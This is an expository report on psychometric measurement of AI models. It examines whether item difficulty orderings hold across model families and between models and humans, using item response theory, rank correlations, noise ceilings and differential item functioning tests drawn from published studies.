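# Instability of item difficulty orderings between model families and relative to humans

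## What item difficulty means and why its order matters

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Each test consists of items, which are single questions or tasks that a grader marks right or wrong. Suppose one developer reports that its model passed 60% of its hacking tasks, and another reports 45% on a different set. These results do not show which model is better at hacking, because the second set may be harder. If the two sets share ten tasks, an analyst can use the results on those tasks to work out how far apart the models are, attribute any remaining difference in scores to the tests, and put all the results on a single scale. Psychometricians, the statisticians of educational and psychological testing, call this linking, and they call the shared tasks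 anchor items.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each grade danger by their own system of levels or thresholds. Stanford University's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI systems, suggests that linking could in principle put these on a common scale. The chapter identifies a lack of data as the obstacle, because linking needs a record of who got which item right, and no study of how far AI helps people towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons releases one. Even with better data, linking assumes that a task that is hard for one developer's models is also hard for another's, and to about the same degree. Whether that holds is an empirical question, but stating it precisely requires some theory of what "hard" means.

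### From answers to difficulties

The raw material is a table with a row for each test-taker, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. The average of a row mixes up two things: how able the test-taker is and how easy the items were. Item response theory (IRT) is a group of statistical models that pull the two apart. They estimate an ability for every test-taker and a difficulty for every item, together, from the pattern of answers. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

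P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering it correctly. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item of difficulty 0, 50% on an item of difficulty 1, and 27% on an item of difficulty 2. The scale is measured in logits, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so one extra logit of ability multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

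That multiplication is the same on every item. The ratio of two models' odds on an item depends only on their abilities, because the difficulty cancels. Stanford University's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, explains that an evaluator can therefore estimate a model's ability from any subset of items with known difficulties, and an item's difficulty from any sample of models. Linking depends on this property. The chapter adds that the property holds only if the Rasch model fits the data.

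Often it does not fit, because some items separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others do. The two-parameter model adds a number for this, the item's discrimination:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Consider two items that both have difficulty 0, one with a discrimination of 2 and the other with 0.5. A model of ability 1 passes the sharp item 88% of the time and the blunt one 62% of the time. For a model of ability −1 the figures are 12% and 38%. So the sharp item is the easier of the two for the strong model and the harder for the weak one, although neither item's difficulty has changed. A ranking by percentage correct can thus depend on who sat the test even where a single IRT model describes everybody. (A three-parameter version adds a floor for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items.)

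*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) advises against using the share of models that fail an item as its difficulty, because difficulty should also reflect how capable the failing and succeeding models are. When every model has answered every item, following this advice does not change the order, since the Rasch model then ranks items exactly as their failure rates do. It matters when results are missing, as most are when two developers share only ten tasks. LiveCodeBench, a test built from programming contests, has results for 72 models on 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells are filled, because the older models faced an earlier and shorter list. The failure rates of its latest problems come from newer and mostly stronger models, which makes those problems look easier than they are.

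### Difficult for whom

Every estimate of difficulty comes from a particular group of test-takers, the calibration set. In educational testing, where IRT was developed and now underlies the SAT and the GRE, that group consists of people. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) brought the method into language processing and also used people for calibration. Its items were 180 pairs of sentences, and the task was to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Nearly 1,000 crowd workers answered each half of the set, and 124 items passed the checks of fit. The researchers then placed a neural network of the time on the human scale. On pairs whose second sentence clearly followed, the network was right 96.5% of the time but ranked at the 45th percentile of the crowd, because nearly everyone finds such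 pairs easy. On contradictions that had divided earlier annotators, an accuracy of 78.9% put it at the 96th percentile.

Those percentiles are a good argument against taking raw accuracy at face value. They also depend on the assumption that the order of item difficulty was the same for the network as for the crowd. The study could not test this because a single network does not provide a difficulty ordering of its own.

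Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object to IRT because its parameters "strongly depend on the employed population of systems and benchmarks". Some of that dependence is harmless. The zero of an IRT scale is a convention, and analysts often set it at the average ability of the calibration group. If they recalibrate on a stronger group, every difficulty drops by the same amount, so the order and spacing of the items stay the same. The dependence becomes a problem when items' difficulties change relative to one another.

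In an invented example, two groups of models answer four items, and the models within each group are equally able.

| Item | Group 1, correct | Group 2, correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 80% |
| C | 40% | 20% |
| D | 20% | 40% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The averages are identical, so total scores don't distinguish the groups. But the difficulty ordering, from easiest to hardest, is A, B, C, D for group 1 and B, A, D, C for group 2. If a tester uses only items A and C, group 1 scores 60% and group 2 scores 40%. With only B and D, the scores are reversed. Which group looks more capable depends entirely on which items are in the test, and if two of the four served as anchor items, the link would also depend on which two were chosen.

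No single set of Rasch difficulties can describe both groups, because the Rasch model requires items to have the same order of difficulty for everyone who answers them. Stanford University traces this requirement to the general theory of measurement. A scale with a fixed unit also needs the gap between any two items to be the same size for everyone, which is a stricter requirement. Evaluators can check both requirements more directly with AI systems than with people, because people remember items they have seen. An evaluator can give the same item a hundred times to a model that starts afresh each time, and the share of successes estimates the model's chance of success on that item.

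### Comparing two orders

A rank correlation is the usual measure of how well two orderings agree. The most common one, Spearman's, replaces each difficulty with its rank and correlates the ranks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders about 0, and reversed orders −1. In the four-item example, every item moves by one place, and the coefficient is 0.6. Kendall's W measures agreement among more than two groups and runs from 0 to 1. It slightly overstates weak agreement, because a handful of unrelated orderings still give a value above zero.

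Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) use both measures in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*. They gave 250 school mathematics problems, in eleven languages, to 102 language models and estimated the difficulties separately for each language. The study bears only indirectly on differences between groups of models, because the test-takers stayed the same and the wording of the items changed, but its results give a rough sense of how much difficulty orderings can differ. The average Spearman correlation between two languages was 0.50, with 0.72 for German and Russian and 0.19 for French and Telugu. Kendall's W was 0.54. Items also differed widely in how stable their ranks were, which a single coefficient does not show. The rank of a typical problem varied across languages with a standard deviation of about 48 places out of 250, compared with under 3 for the most stable problem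 and 92 for the least stable.

A rank correlation uses only the order of item difficulties, not the distances between them. If a test has many items of nearly equal difficulty, small changes can reorder them and produce a low correlation even though no item's difficulty has changed by an important amount. When items range from trivial to impossible, the easiest and hardest keep their places and the correlation is high, though items in the middle may have shifted enough to matter for a link.

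Difficulty estimates are also noisy when they come from few test-takers. If the true pass rate of an item is 50%, the estimate from a random sample of 12 models will typically be off by 14 percentage points, and the estimate from 1,000 people by less than 2. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* uses 12 models and reports that they are enough for stable difficulties. It records each model's success rate over repeated attempts at an item, which helps by reducing the noise in each model's result but doesn't reduce the error that comes from which 12 models were sampled.

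Noise in the difficulty estimates limits how strongly two groups' estimates can correlate. One way to estimate this limit is to split one group at random into halves, estimate the item difficulties in each half, and correlate the two sets. Because both halves come from the same group, a correlation below 1 reflects noise rather than a difference between groups. If the halves correlate at 0.6, a standard correction for the full group's having twice as many test-takers (twice the correlation, divided by one plus the correlation) puts its reliability at 0.75. If the other group is equally reliable, two groups with exactly the same true ordering would correlate at only about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then suggest a true correlation of about 0.67.

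Dhar and colleagues ran a check of this kind. They refitted their two- and three-parameter models on separate halves of the pool and found strong agreement within each language, so noise is not the main reason difficulty estimates differ between languages. Without this check, a low correlation is hard to interpret. For example, in *RIDE* (2025), a paper on making mathematics problems harder for language models, IRT difficulties from 35 models had a rank correlation of 0.34 with human ratings of the problems. When the calibration set contained only Alibaba's Qwen models, the correlation was 0.28. But the Qwen-only estimates also rested on fewer responses, so some of that small drop may be noise.

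### Unequal chances at equal ability

Rank correlation describes a whole test. The corresponding idea for a single item is differential item functioning (DIF). Under the standard definition, an item shows DIF when test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly.

Psychometricians call a plain gap in scores between groups "impact", and distinguish it from differential item functioning (DIF). If one family of models has an ability of 1 and another an ability of 0, they pass an item of difficulty 0 73% and 50% of the time, respectively. This 23-point gap involves no DIF, because the item is equally difficult for both families. If both families instead have an ability of 0, but the item is 0.8 logits harder for the second, they pass it 50% and 31% of the time, and the gap is due entirely to DIF. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*,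 an earlier edition of the Stanford textbook, suggest that DIF might arise in mathematics items that use the typesetting language LaTeX, which proprietary models may read better than open ones because of their training data. They distinguish uniform DIF, which favours one group at every level of ability, from non-uniform DIF, which favours one group among weak test-takers and the other among strong ones.

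Under the Rasch model, if two items swap order between groups by more than noise would explain, at least one of them has DIF. But DIF does not always change the order. An item can become half a logit harder for one group and keep its rank if its nearest neighbour is a full logit away.

Response data alone cannot show which items have DIF. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, demonstrate this with five items. Three are equally hard for both groups, and the other two are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. Suppose an analyst wrongly assumes that the fifth item is equally hard for both groups. The second group's average ability then appears 0.8 logits higher than it is, the first three items appear 0.8 logits harder for that group, and the fourth appears 0.2 logits harder. This account and the true one predict the same answers, so more response data cannot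 distinguish them. The data do show how the items' relative difficulties differ between groups. On either account, the fifth item is 0.8 logits easier relative to the first for the second group than for the first group. Determining which of those two items has DIF requires an assumption from outside the data about which items are equally hard for both groups.

DIF does not by itself make an item unfair or faulty. Wallin and Huang treat a flagged item as a reason to look at its content. This check matters for hazard results because an item on which one model family does surprisingly well may be badly written, or it may be the first sign of a real and specific skill.

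### Which groups

The *Validity* chapter of Stanford University's textbook notes that in AI evaluation, the groups compared in an analysis of differential item functioning (DIF) are typically model families, architectures or training methods. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a line of descent, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemini models. Comparing model families is a direct case of the two developers' problem, since each developer will have calibrated its tasks mainly on its own models.

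Humans and models differ more from each other than model families do. Comparing item difficulty between them matters because difficulty labels often come from people, as when experts rate how hard a task is or testers time how long professionals need for it. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI systems, makes measurement invariance a condition of any such comparison, meaning that items must relate to the underlying trait in the same way in both populations. The paper demonstrates a failure of invariance with a personality test, which has no correct answers, so the example supports the requirement but does not show how often ability items violate it. Disagreement between people and models would not show that model families disagree with each other, because all of them might depart from the human order in the same direction.

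A third comparison, between older and newer models, arises even within one company. Developers calibrate anchor items on their current models and then use them to test later ones, whose training data may include the items or discussions of them. This comparison is also the hardest to make at equal ability because newer models are usually stronger. If the weakest new model outperforms the best old one, no old and new models of equal ability exist to compare.

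## Correlations between human difficulty and model difficulty

The direct way to learn whether people and models find the same items hard is to give both groups the same test, estimate item difficulty separately from each group's answers, and correlate the estimates. The few studies that do exactly this report correlations from slightly below zero to 0.87, too wide a range for an average to mean much. The results vary partly because researchers define "difficulty for models" differently.

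### Three meanings of model difficulty

Some researchers give models the items and record which ones they get wrong. Others have a model answer as a student would, mistakes included, and estimate difficulty from those answers. Still others show a model an item, sometimes with the correct answer, and ask how hard people will find it. The last two methods measure how well a model can simulate or predict human performance. Only the first gives direct evidence on whether difficulty carries over, because a link between two developers' tests would use the models' own right and wrong answers.

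The correlation between model and human difficulty can depend heavily on the model's instructions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 15 fraction-subtraction items that 536 middle-school students had answered. When Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, in its reasoning mode, was asked to predict a typical student's answers, the resulting difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the students' difficulties. The correlation rose to 0.86 when each simulated student was given a random list of skills mastered and not mastered, such as borrowing from the whole number, and to 0.90 when the mix of skill lists matched the real students. The model and the items stayed the same, so the instructions produced the whole change. Asking models to rate difficulty directly has worked less well. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*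 (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) had ten models rate 1,031 items from Brazil's national high school exam, for which official IRT difficulties exist. The best models reached a moderate rank correlation, and the models systematically underestimated difficulty. Zhou, Liu and colleagues note that human experts' ratings of difficulty also agree only moderately with students' results.

### A thousand crowd workers and a thousand small networks

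Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019) made an early and unusually large comparison of human and model difficulty in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*. They had tested a single network in 2016, and this time they built many. They wanted a cheap substitute for human responses, because training sets contain hundreds of thousands of examples, too many to pay people to answer. Networks could fill that role if the same examples were hard for both networks and people.

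The human answers came from 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers had judged sentence pairs of the same kind as in the 2016 study and had labeled snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. For each task, the researchers trained 1,000 LSTMs, a type of neural network that reads a sentence word by word.

IRT needs test-takers of varied ability, and a thousand identically trained networks would all have been about equally good. So the researchers gave each network a random part of the training data and replaced some of the correct labels with wrong ones. Networks with less data and more wrong labels ended up weaker. The researchers then fitted one Rasch model to the people's answers and another to the networks' answers, and compared the two difficulty orders. They repeated this with a more elaborate network that has an external memory.

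On the sentence pairs, the rank correlation between human and network difficulty was 0.41 for the LSTMs and 0.50 for the memory networks. On the film reviews it was 0.33 and 0.39. The noise ceiling, the highest correlation that noise would allow, was far higher. Difficulties from two halves of the human answers correlated at 0.992 for the sentence pairs and 0.987 for the reviews. With a thousand test-takers on each side, sampling noise can explain almost none of the gap between 0.4 and 0.99, so the two groups found different items hard. On the sentence pairs, an item's rank among networks differed from its rank among people by about 40 places on average, compared with about 60 for two unrelated orderings of a set that size (about 180 items).

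Some of the disagreements are easy to understand. The sentences "Two dogs playing in snow" and "A cat sleeps on floor" are officially labeled a contradiction. This pair was the easiest item for the LSTMs but ranked 168th for people, close to the hardest, because many workers saw no contradiction. Their reading was reasonable, since a cat can sleep indoors while dogs play outside, and the official answer is correct only if both sentences describe the same scene. In another pair, a girl is unwrapping an item, and the second sentence says she will find out what is under the paper. That pair ranked 55th for people and 172nd for the LSTMs. Among the reviews, a snippet that recommends a film just by naming Anthony Hopkins ranked 9th for people, who know the actor's reputation, and 103rd for the LSTMs, which had few words to use as evidence.

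These results are weak evidence about current models, as the Hopkins example also shows. The 2019 networks learned one task from labelled examples and had almost no other knowledge, whereas a current language model has been trained on a great deal of text about Anthony Hopkins. The results are also of limited use for comparing developers, because the crowd was artificial. Its members shared an architecture and a source of data, and differed in how much of the data they received and how badly the researchers had corrupted it. They therefore resemble one model family at various stages of training more than they resemble models from several developers.

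Lalor and colleagues found that item difficulty for the more elaborate network matched human difficulty more closely on both tasks, and they expected the match to improve with more sophisticated models such as Google's 2018 language model BERT. If that trend had continued, human and model difficulty might have converged by now.

### Current models on school and medical exams

Human and model difficulty orderings had not converged by 2025, at least among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 such models from the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen families in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* The largest had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. The models answered 504 multiple-choice reading questions from Cambridge tests for learners of English, and 549 questions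 on reading, US history and economics from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which American schoolchildren take.

The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to the correct letter, averaged over four arrangements of the options because models tend to favour certain positions. This still measures the model's own answers, but it is finer than marking them right or wrong because it separates an item on which the model is 99% confident in the right option from one on which it barely prefers that option. Large models were far more confident than students as a group, so the researchers flattened the probabilities to match the spread of students' choices as closely as possible. They did this on the same items they used for the comparison, and describe the results as a best case for the models.

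Correlations between a model's probability and the share of students who answered correctly were highest on the Cambridge items for intermediate learners (level B1), ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across the 18 models. Correlations on the NAEP items were less consistent, and most of the statistically significant ones were in reading and in eighth-grade history.

A second analysis compared the models with the average student described by NAEP's own IRT parameters. Some correlations on fourth-grade history items were significantly negative, meaning that the models were more confident on items that students found harder. It is safer to read these correlations as near zero than as evidence that the difficulty order in history is reversed. Few correlations in this analysis were significant in either direction, and about one in twenty would be significant by chance. The models also resembled each other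 closely, so a fluke in one small set of items would appear in several models at once. In addition, some history and economics items came with pictures, which the models received only as text descriptions, so students and models did not always answer exactly the same question.

Larger models did not agree with students on item difficulty better than smaller ones, and no model family stood out. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models order items more as humans do. The models' probabilities correlated much more strongly with each other than with the students' results, which suggests that all the models shared much of their deviation from the human ordering.

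Medical licensing exams give a similar result with newer models. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, gave 13 open-weight models items from the exams for American doctors and physician assistants, and compared each model separately with the items' difficulty for human candidates. The comparison used 466 items from the doctors' exam and 370 from the physician assistants' exam. When the models' answers were scored as right or wrong, the best model had a rank correlation of 0.27 with human difficulty on each exam, and the worst had about 0.08. When the comparison used the probability each model gave to the correct answer, the best correlations were 0.33 and 0.39.

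Even these modest figures flatter the models somewhat, because each is the highest of 13. The model with the best right-or-wrong record on the doctors' exam, a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, managed only 0.12 on the other exam. (The doctors' items had been public since 2024, so some models may have seen them in training. The other exam's difficulties were never public, and its results were much the same.)

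The study also shows that a model's guesses about human difficulty can diverge widely from its own performance. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered the doctors' items in a pattern that correlated with human difficulty at 0.08. When it was asked which of two items candidates would find harder, its judgements correlated with human difficulty at 0.42. A paper that reported only the second number as the model's "difficulty" would mislead readers about which items Gemma gets wrong.

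A single model's right-or-wrong record also has a low ceiling of its own. It sorts the items into two piles, and two piles cannot reproduce a full ranking. Suppose a model fails exactly the items that people find hardest, which is the best possible agreement. If p is the share of items it gets right, its rank correlation with human difficulty is still only

√(3 × p × (1 − p))

A model that answers half the items correctly can have a correlation with human difficulty of at most 0.87. The limit falls to 0.52 at 90% correct, 0.38 at 95%, and 0.17 at 99%. A correlation of 0.27 is therefore low for a model that scores 50%, but about 70% of the maximum for one that scores 95%. Xiong and colleagues also note that a model that answers nearly everything correctly gives too little variation to distinguish the items, while a very weak model makes many errors that need not follow the human order. Combining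 many models' results would ease the problem of having only two possible results per item, since the share of models that fail an item can take many values.

### Competition mathematics without any people

*RIDE* combines results from 35 models on 2,000 mathematics problems and appears to contain the largest comparison of human and model difficulty. Each problem has a difficulty level on the scale of Art of Problem Solving, an American organisation that trains students for mathematics competitions. The paper treats these levels as human-perceived difficulty. The models' average accuracy within each level had a rank correlation of −0.52 with the level, meaning that accuracy tended to fall as levels rose. Across individual problems, the correlation between level and IRT difficulty was 0.34.

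The larger figure is less reliable because averaging within levels hides all the variation among problems of the same level and leaves very few points to correlate. The paper's two coefficients for this comparison (−0.5152 for Spearman's and −0.5111 for Kendall's, another rank correlation) exactly match values that ten levels without ties can produce. Ten pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least this strong about one time in eight. The figure of 0.34 is based on 2,000 problems and is much more precise.

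But neither number compares models with people. The problems and their difficulty levels come from *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a data set compiled largely from an online mathematics forum. *DeepMath-103K* assigned the levels by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o the Art of Problem Solving guidelines, having it rate each problem six times, and averaging the ratings. The "human" difficulty in *RIDE* is therefore GPT-4o's guess at human difficulty, and the 0.34 measures how well that guess predicts which problems other models get wrong. It should not count as evidence about people. This is a reason to check where a difficulty label came from before using it to choose test items.

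### The best case for agreement

The strongest evidence that people and models can share a difficulty order comes from college algebra. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (Liu, Bhandari and Pardos, 2024) used 20 items from one textbook lesson on linear equations, each answered by at least 99 American undergraduates. The researchers ran six models 150 times each, treated every run as a separate test-taker, and fitted a Rasch model to each group. They wanted the models to stand in for students, but the prompt contained only the questions, so the models gave their own answers rather than imitating students.

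| Source of the difficulty estimates | Rank correlation with all the students |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 |
| Cohere Command R Plus | 0.72 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 | −0.07 |
| Mixture of the models | 0.86 |
| 50 of the students | 0.89 |

On this test GPT-3.5, or a mixture of models, recovered the students' order about as well as 50 students did. This comparison understates how well the models did, because the 50 students belonged to the group that supplied the reference difficulties, and part of a group always correlates with the whole. If two separate halves of a group correlate at r, each half correlates with the whole at about √((1 + r)/2), so the 50 students' correlation of 0.89 with the full group implies that two separate groups of 50 would have correlated at only about 0.58. The usual correction then puts the reliability of the full group's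 estimates at about 0.74. Even a perfect measure of the true order would correlate with these estimates at only about 0.86, the square root of the reliability, so GPT-3.5 and the mixture are at the noise ceiling.

There are good reasons not to generalise from this result. With 20 items, a correlation of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.7 to 0.95, and GPT-3.5 was the best of six models. Building the mixture also required student data. The researchers matched individual students to the simulated test-taker whose answers were most similar, then sampled from the models in the resulting proportions.

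The 150 runs of one model also differ less than 150 people do. The standard deviation of ability was between 0.29 and 0.58 logits within each model, compared with 0.98 among the students. Running one model many times measures its strengths and weaknesses precisely, but other models may not share them. For example, Llama 3's average ability was close to GPT-3.5's (0.37 logits against 0.27), but the correlation between its item difficulties and the students' was 0.32. An evaluator who had tried only Llama 3 would have reached the opposite conclusion about algebra.

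The difficulty estimates differed in size even though their order agreed. GPT-3.5's estimates had a root mean square error of 1.90 logits relative to the students' difficulties, which ranged only from about −2 to 2, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues point out. Some of that error may be a uniform shift, which linking the two scales can remove, but a stretched or compressed scale is harder to correct.

The experiment depended on GPT-3.5 making mistakes, so it would also be hard to repeat with the best current models, which would probably answer nearly all 20 items correctly in every run.

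### Whether "weak" is the right word

Researchers interpret similar correlations differently. Lalor and colleagues call their correlations of 0.33 to 0.50 "medium to large", following a common convention in psychology. Säuberli and colleagues found correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 on their best set of items and judged them too low for models to replace students in trials of new questions. Comparing each correlation with the highest value it could have taken is more informative than either label.

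| Study | Items | Correlation | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lalor and colleagues | Sentence pairs | 0.41 to 0.50 | About 0.99 |
| Lalor and colleagues | Film reviews | 0.33 to 0.39 | About 0.99 |
| Säuberli and colleagues | Intermediate English reading | 0.32 to 0.56 | Probably close to 1 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Medical exams, right or wrong answers | 0.27 at best | 0.52 if the model scores 90% |
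| Liu and colleagues | College algebra | −0.07 to 0.87 | About 0.86 |

The ceiling for the English reading items is inferred from the NAEP items, on which students' actual results correlated at close to 1.0 with the IRT model's predictions for an average student. That ceiling is generous, since NAEP had fitted the model to students' answers, but human results from tests of this size contain little noise. The low correlations for the sentence pairs, the film reviews and the reading items are therefore real. The medical figures may understate the agreement by a factor of two or more, depending on how well each model scored.

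A raw coefficient can also overstate how closely models match humans. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models' answers to workplace-psychology questionnaires with those of Lithuanian respondents. On one questionnaire, 10 of the models passed the usual threshold for an identical structure on an index of similarity to the human answers, but scored no higher than random shuffling of the items would give. Questionnaires have no correct answers, so the finding isn't evidence about difficulty, but the same check would be worth running on a difficulty correlation from a test as short as the algebra one.

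A narrow range of items also lowers a correlation, and a formula gives the size of the effect. When the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, a correlation of r over the full range becomes

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

among selected items, where u is the spread of the selected items' difficulties as a fraction of the full spread. Halving the spread turns a correlation of 0.6 into 0.35. Several of these studies involve selection of this kind. Säuberli and colleagues computed their Cambridge correlations separately for each level of learner, and each level's items suit learners of roughly one standard. He and colleagues discarded most problems below level 5, which will have lowered the 0.34 in *RIDE*. The algebra items, by contrast, covered about four logits. An average student would pass the easiest about 88% of the time and the hardest about 12%, and that spread makes the order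 easier to recover.

The narrow-range figures still measure how well the difficulty orders agree within the range of items a test uses, which is what matters to anyone using that test. They don't measure how well people and models would agree over a wider range.

If difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution for both people and models, a rank correlation of 0.41 means that the item people find harder in a pair is also harder for models about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.87 raises this to about 84%, and the correlation of 0.99 between two halves of the human crowd means the halves agree on about 96% of pairs. An evaluator who ranks two randomly chosen tasks by human difficulty should therefore expect the order to be reversed for models about one time in three if the tasks behave like the 2019 sentence pairs, and less often when the two tasks are far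 apart in difficulty for people.

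## Tests that compare groups at equal ability

Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) compare test-takers of equal ability from two groups, one item at a time. They show which items the groups differ on, which rank correlations don't. Psychometricians have used them for decades to find exam questions that disadvantage particular groups, such as second-language speakers. Researchers have only recently applied them to language models.

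### How the test works

Suppose a tester wants to know whether item 7 of a 22-item test works differently for students and chatbots. The tester needs a measure of ability, and a common choice is the rest score, the number of the other 21 items a test-taker got right. The rest score leaves out item 7 so that the item doesn't affect the measure it is compared against.

The tester then fits a logistic regression that predicts success on item 7:

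log-odds of a correct answer = b0 + b1 × rest score + b2 × group + b3 × (rest score × group)

Here "group" is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If b0 = −3 and b1 = 0.2, a student with a rest score of 15 has a 50% chance of success. If b2 = 1 and b3 = 0 as well, a chatbot with the same rest score has a 73% chance. The DIF is uniform because chatbots have an advantage of one logit at every score. If instead b2 = 1.5 and b3 = −0.1, the DIF is non-uniform because the chatbots' advantage shrinks as scores rise and then reverses. At a rest score of 10, chatbots have a 38% chance and students 27%. At 15 both have a 50% chance, and at 20 chatbots have a 62% chance and students 73%.

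To check whether the data support b2 and b3, the tester fits the model with the rest score alone, then adds the group, and then adds the interaction. Each addition improves the fit a little even when its true coefficient is zero, but in that case twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The tester therefore treats an addition as significant when twice the gain is above 3.84.

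In a large sample even a trivial shift is statistically significant, so testers also set a minimum size. Under a convention from the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, a shift is moderate when the groups' odds of success differ by a factor of about 1.53 (0.43 logits) and large when they differ by a factor of 1.89 (0.64 logits). *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) translates these thresholds into percentages. If one group has a 50% chance of success, the other has about 39% at the moderate threshold and 35% at the large one.

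The older Mantel–Haenszel method needs no regression. It sorts test-takers into bands by score, compares the two groups' odds of success on the item within each band, and averages the results. It suits uniform DIF, but a group's advantage at low scores can cancel its disadvantage at high ones.

Both methods depend on the matching score. Wallin and Huang explain that a rest score leaves out the item under study but keeps any other items that favour one group. Students and chatbots with the same rest score may then differ in ability, and that difference distorts the result for item 7. A DIF test therefore measures how much an item's difficulty shifts between groups relative to the other items.

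### Students and chatbots on two exams

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied both methods to two multiple-choice tests. One was a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high school students, and the other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with over 4,800 respondents. The chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of three families: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.5 Sonnet. In 20 separate sessions, each model received the whole test as a PDF and returned a list of answers.

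The researchers treated each session as a test-taker and pooled all six models into one group. They dropped students whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range. They flagged an item if the group or interaction term in the regression was significant and the two terms together raised McFadden's R², a measure of fit, by at least 0.035.

The DIF analysis flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 exam items. Of the flagged chemistry items, four favoured chatbots and six favoured students. Of the flagged exam items, six favoured chatbots and four favoured students. DIF was non-uniform for three of the flagged chemistry items and seven of the flagged exam items. Two subject experts reviewed the flagged items. The paper also reports the share of correct answers for each chemistry item.

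| Chemistry item | Students, correct | Chatbots, correct | Favours | What the item requires, according to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56% | 86% | Chatbots | Knowing that table salt dissolves into ions, not atoms |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Chatbots | Tracking concentration through a series of steps |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Chatbots | Applying conservation of matter to a whole system |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Chatbots | Assigning oxidation states |
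| 5 | 92% | 80% | Students | No description |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Students | Reading diagrams of solutions |
| 7 | 97% | 67% | Students | Reading diagrams of solutions |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | Students | Careful reading and a multi-step calculation |
| 15 | 78% | 36% | Students | Noticing that gas volumes share the same conditions |
| 22 | 66% | 24% | Students | No description |

The gaps are large even though the two groups had similar average scores, 71% for the students and 76% for the chatbots. Item 17 was the third hardest for students, but nearly every chatbot run got it right. Item 7 was one of the two easiest for students and the seventh hardest for chatbots. Across all 22 items, the Spearman correlation between the students' and chatbots' shares of correct answers is about 0.04. The paper doesn't report this correlation, which was calculated for this report from the published table.

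With 22 items, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.5. The true correlation could therefore be as high as the 0.41 to 0.50 that Lalor and colleagues found on sentence pairs, but probably not as high as GPT-3.5's 0.87 in college algebra. Sampling error in the students' scores explains little of the disagreement, because the share correct among 931 students is accurate to within about two percentage points. The disagreement also doesn't come only from chatbots getting everything right. Chatbots scored 98% or more on seven items, and students' scores on those items ranged from 48% to 97%.

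### How far to trust the flags

To measure false alarms, the researchers reran both methods 50 times on each test, replacing the chatbots with a random sample of 60 people. Both groups then came from the same population, so every flag was false. The regression flagged no items on the entrance exam. In chemistry it flagged item 14 once, items 6, 7 and 8 twice each, and items 5, 9 and 10 between 8 and 11 times each. At least 92% of students had answered each of those last three items correctly, and success on them barely correlated with success on the rest of the test (0.04 to 0.11). The researchers therefore recommend using the regression only on items whose correlation with the score on the rest of the test is at least 0.20. That rule removes item 5 from the table above.

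Zeinfeld and colleagues' counts only partly support their conclusion that the regression is reliable and Mantel–Haenszel is too noisy to use alone. Across both tests, Mantel–Haenszel produced 95 false flags in 3,100 chances, or 3%, below the 5% that its significance threshold allows. In chemistry, it produced 28 false flags, while the regression produced at least 31, concentrated in a few items.

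A more serious problem is that the two methods contradict each other about which group an item favours. Mantel–Haenszel flagged 17 chemistry items and 29 exam items, including all 20 that the regression flagged. The published directions for those 20 are all reversed between the two methods. Noise would not produce a perfect reversal, so one set of labels is probably the wrong way round. The raw scores suggest that the regression's labels are correct. On item 16, for example, chatbots scored 92% and students 43%, and an advantage that large could hardly become a disadvantage after matching when the groups' averages are so close. The paper's text also says that the regression flagged chemistry item 1 in the chatbots' favour, but its table of regression results omits that item.

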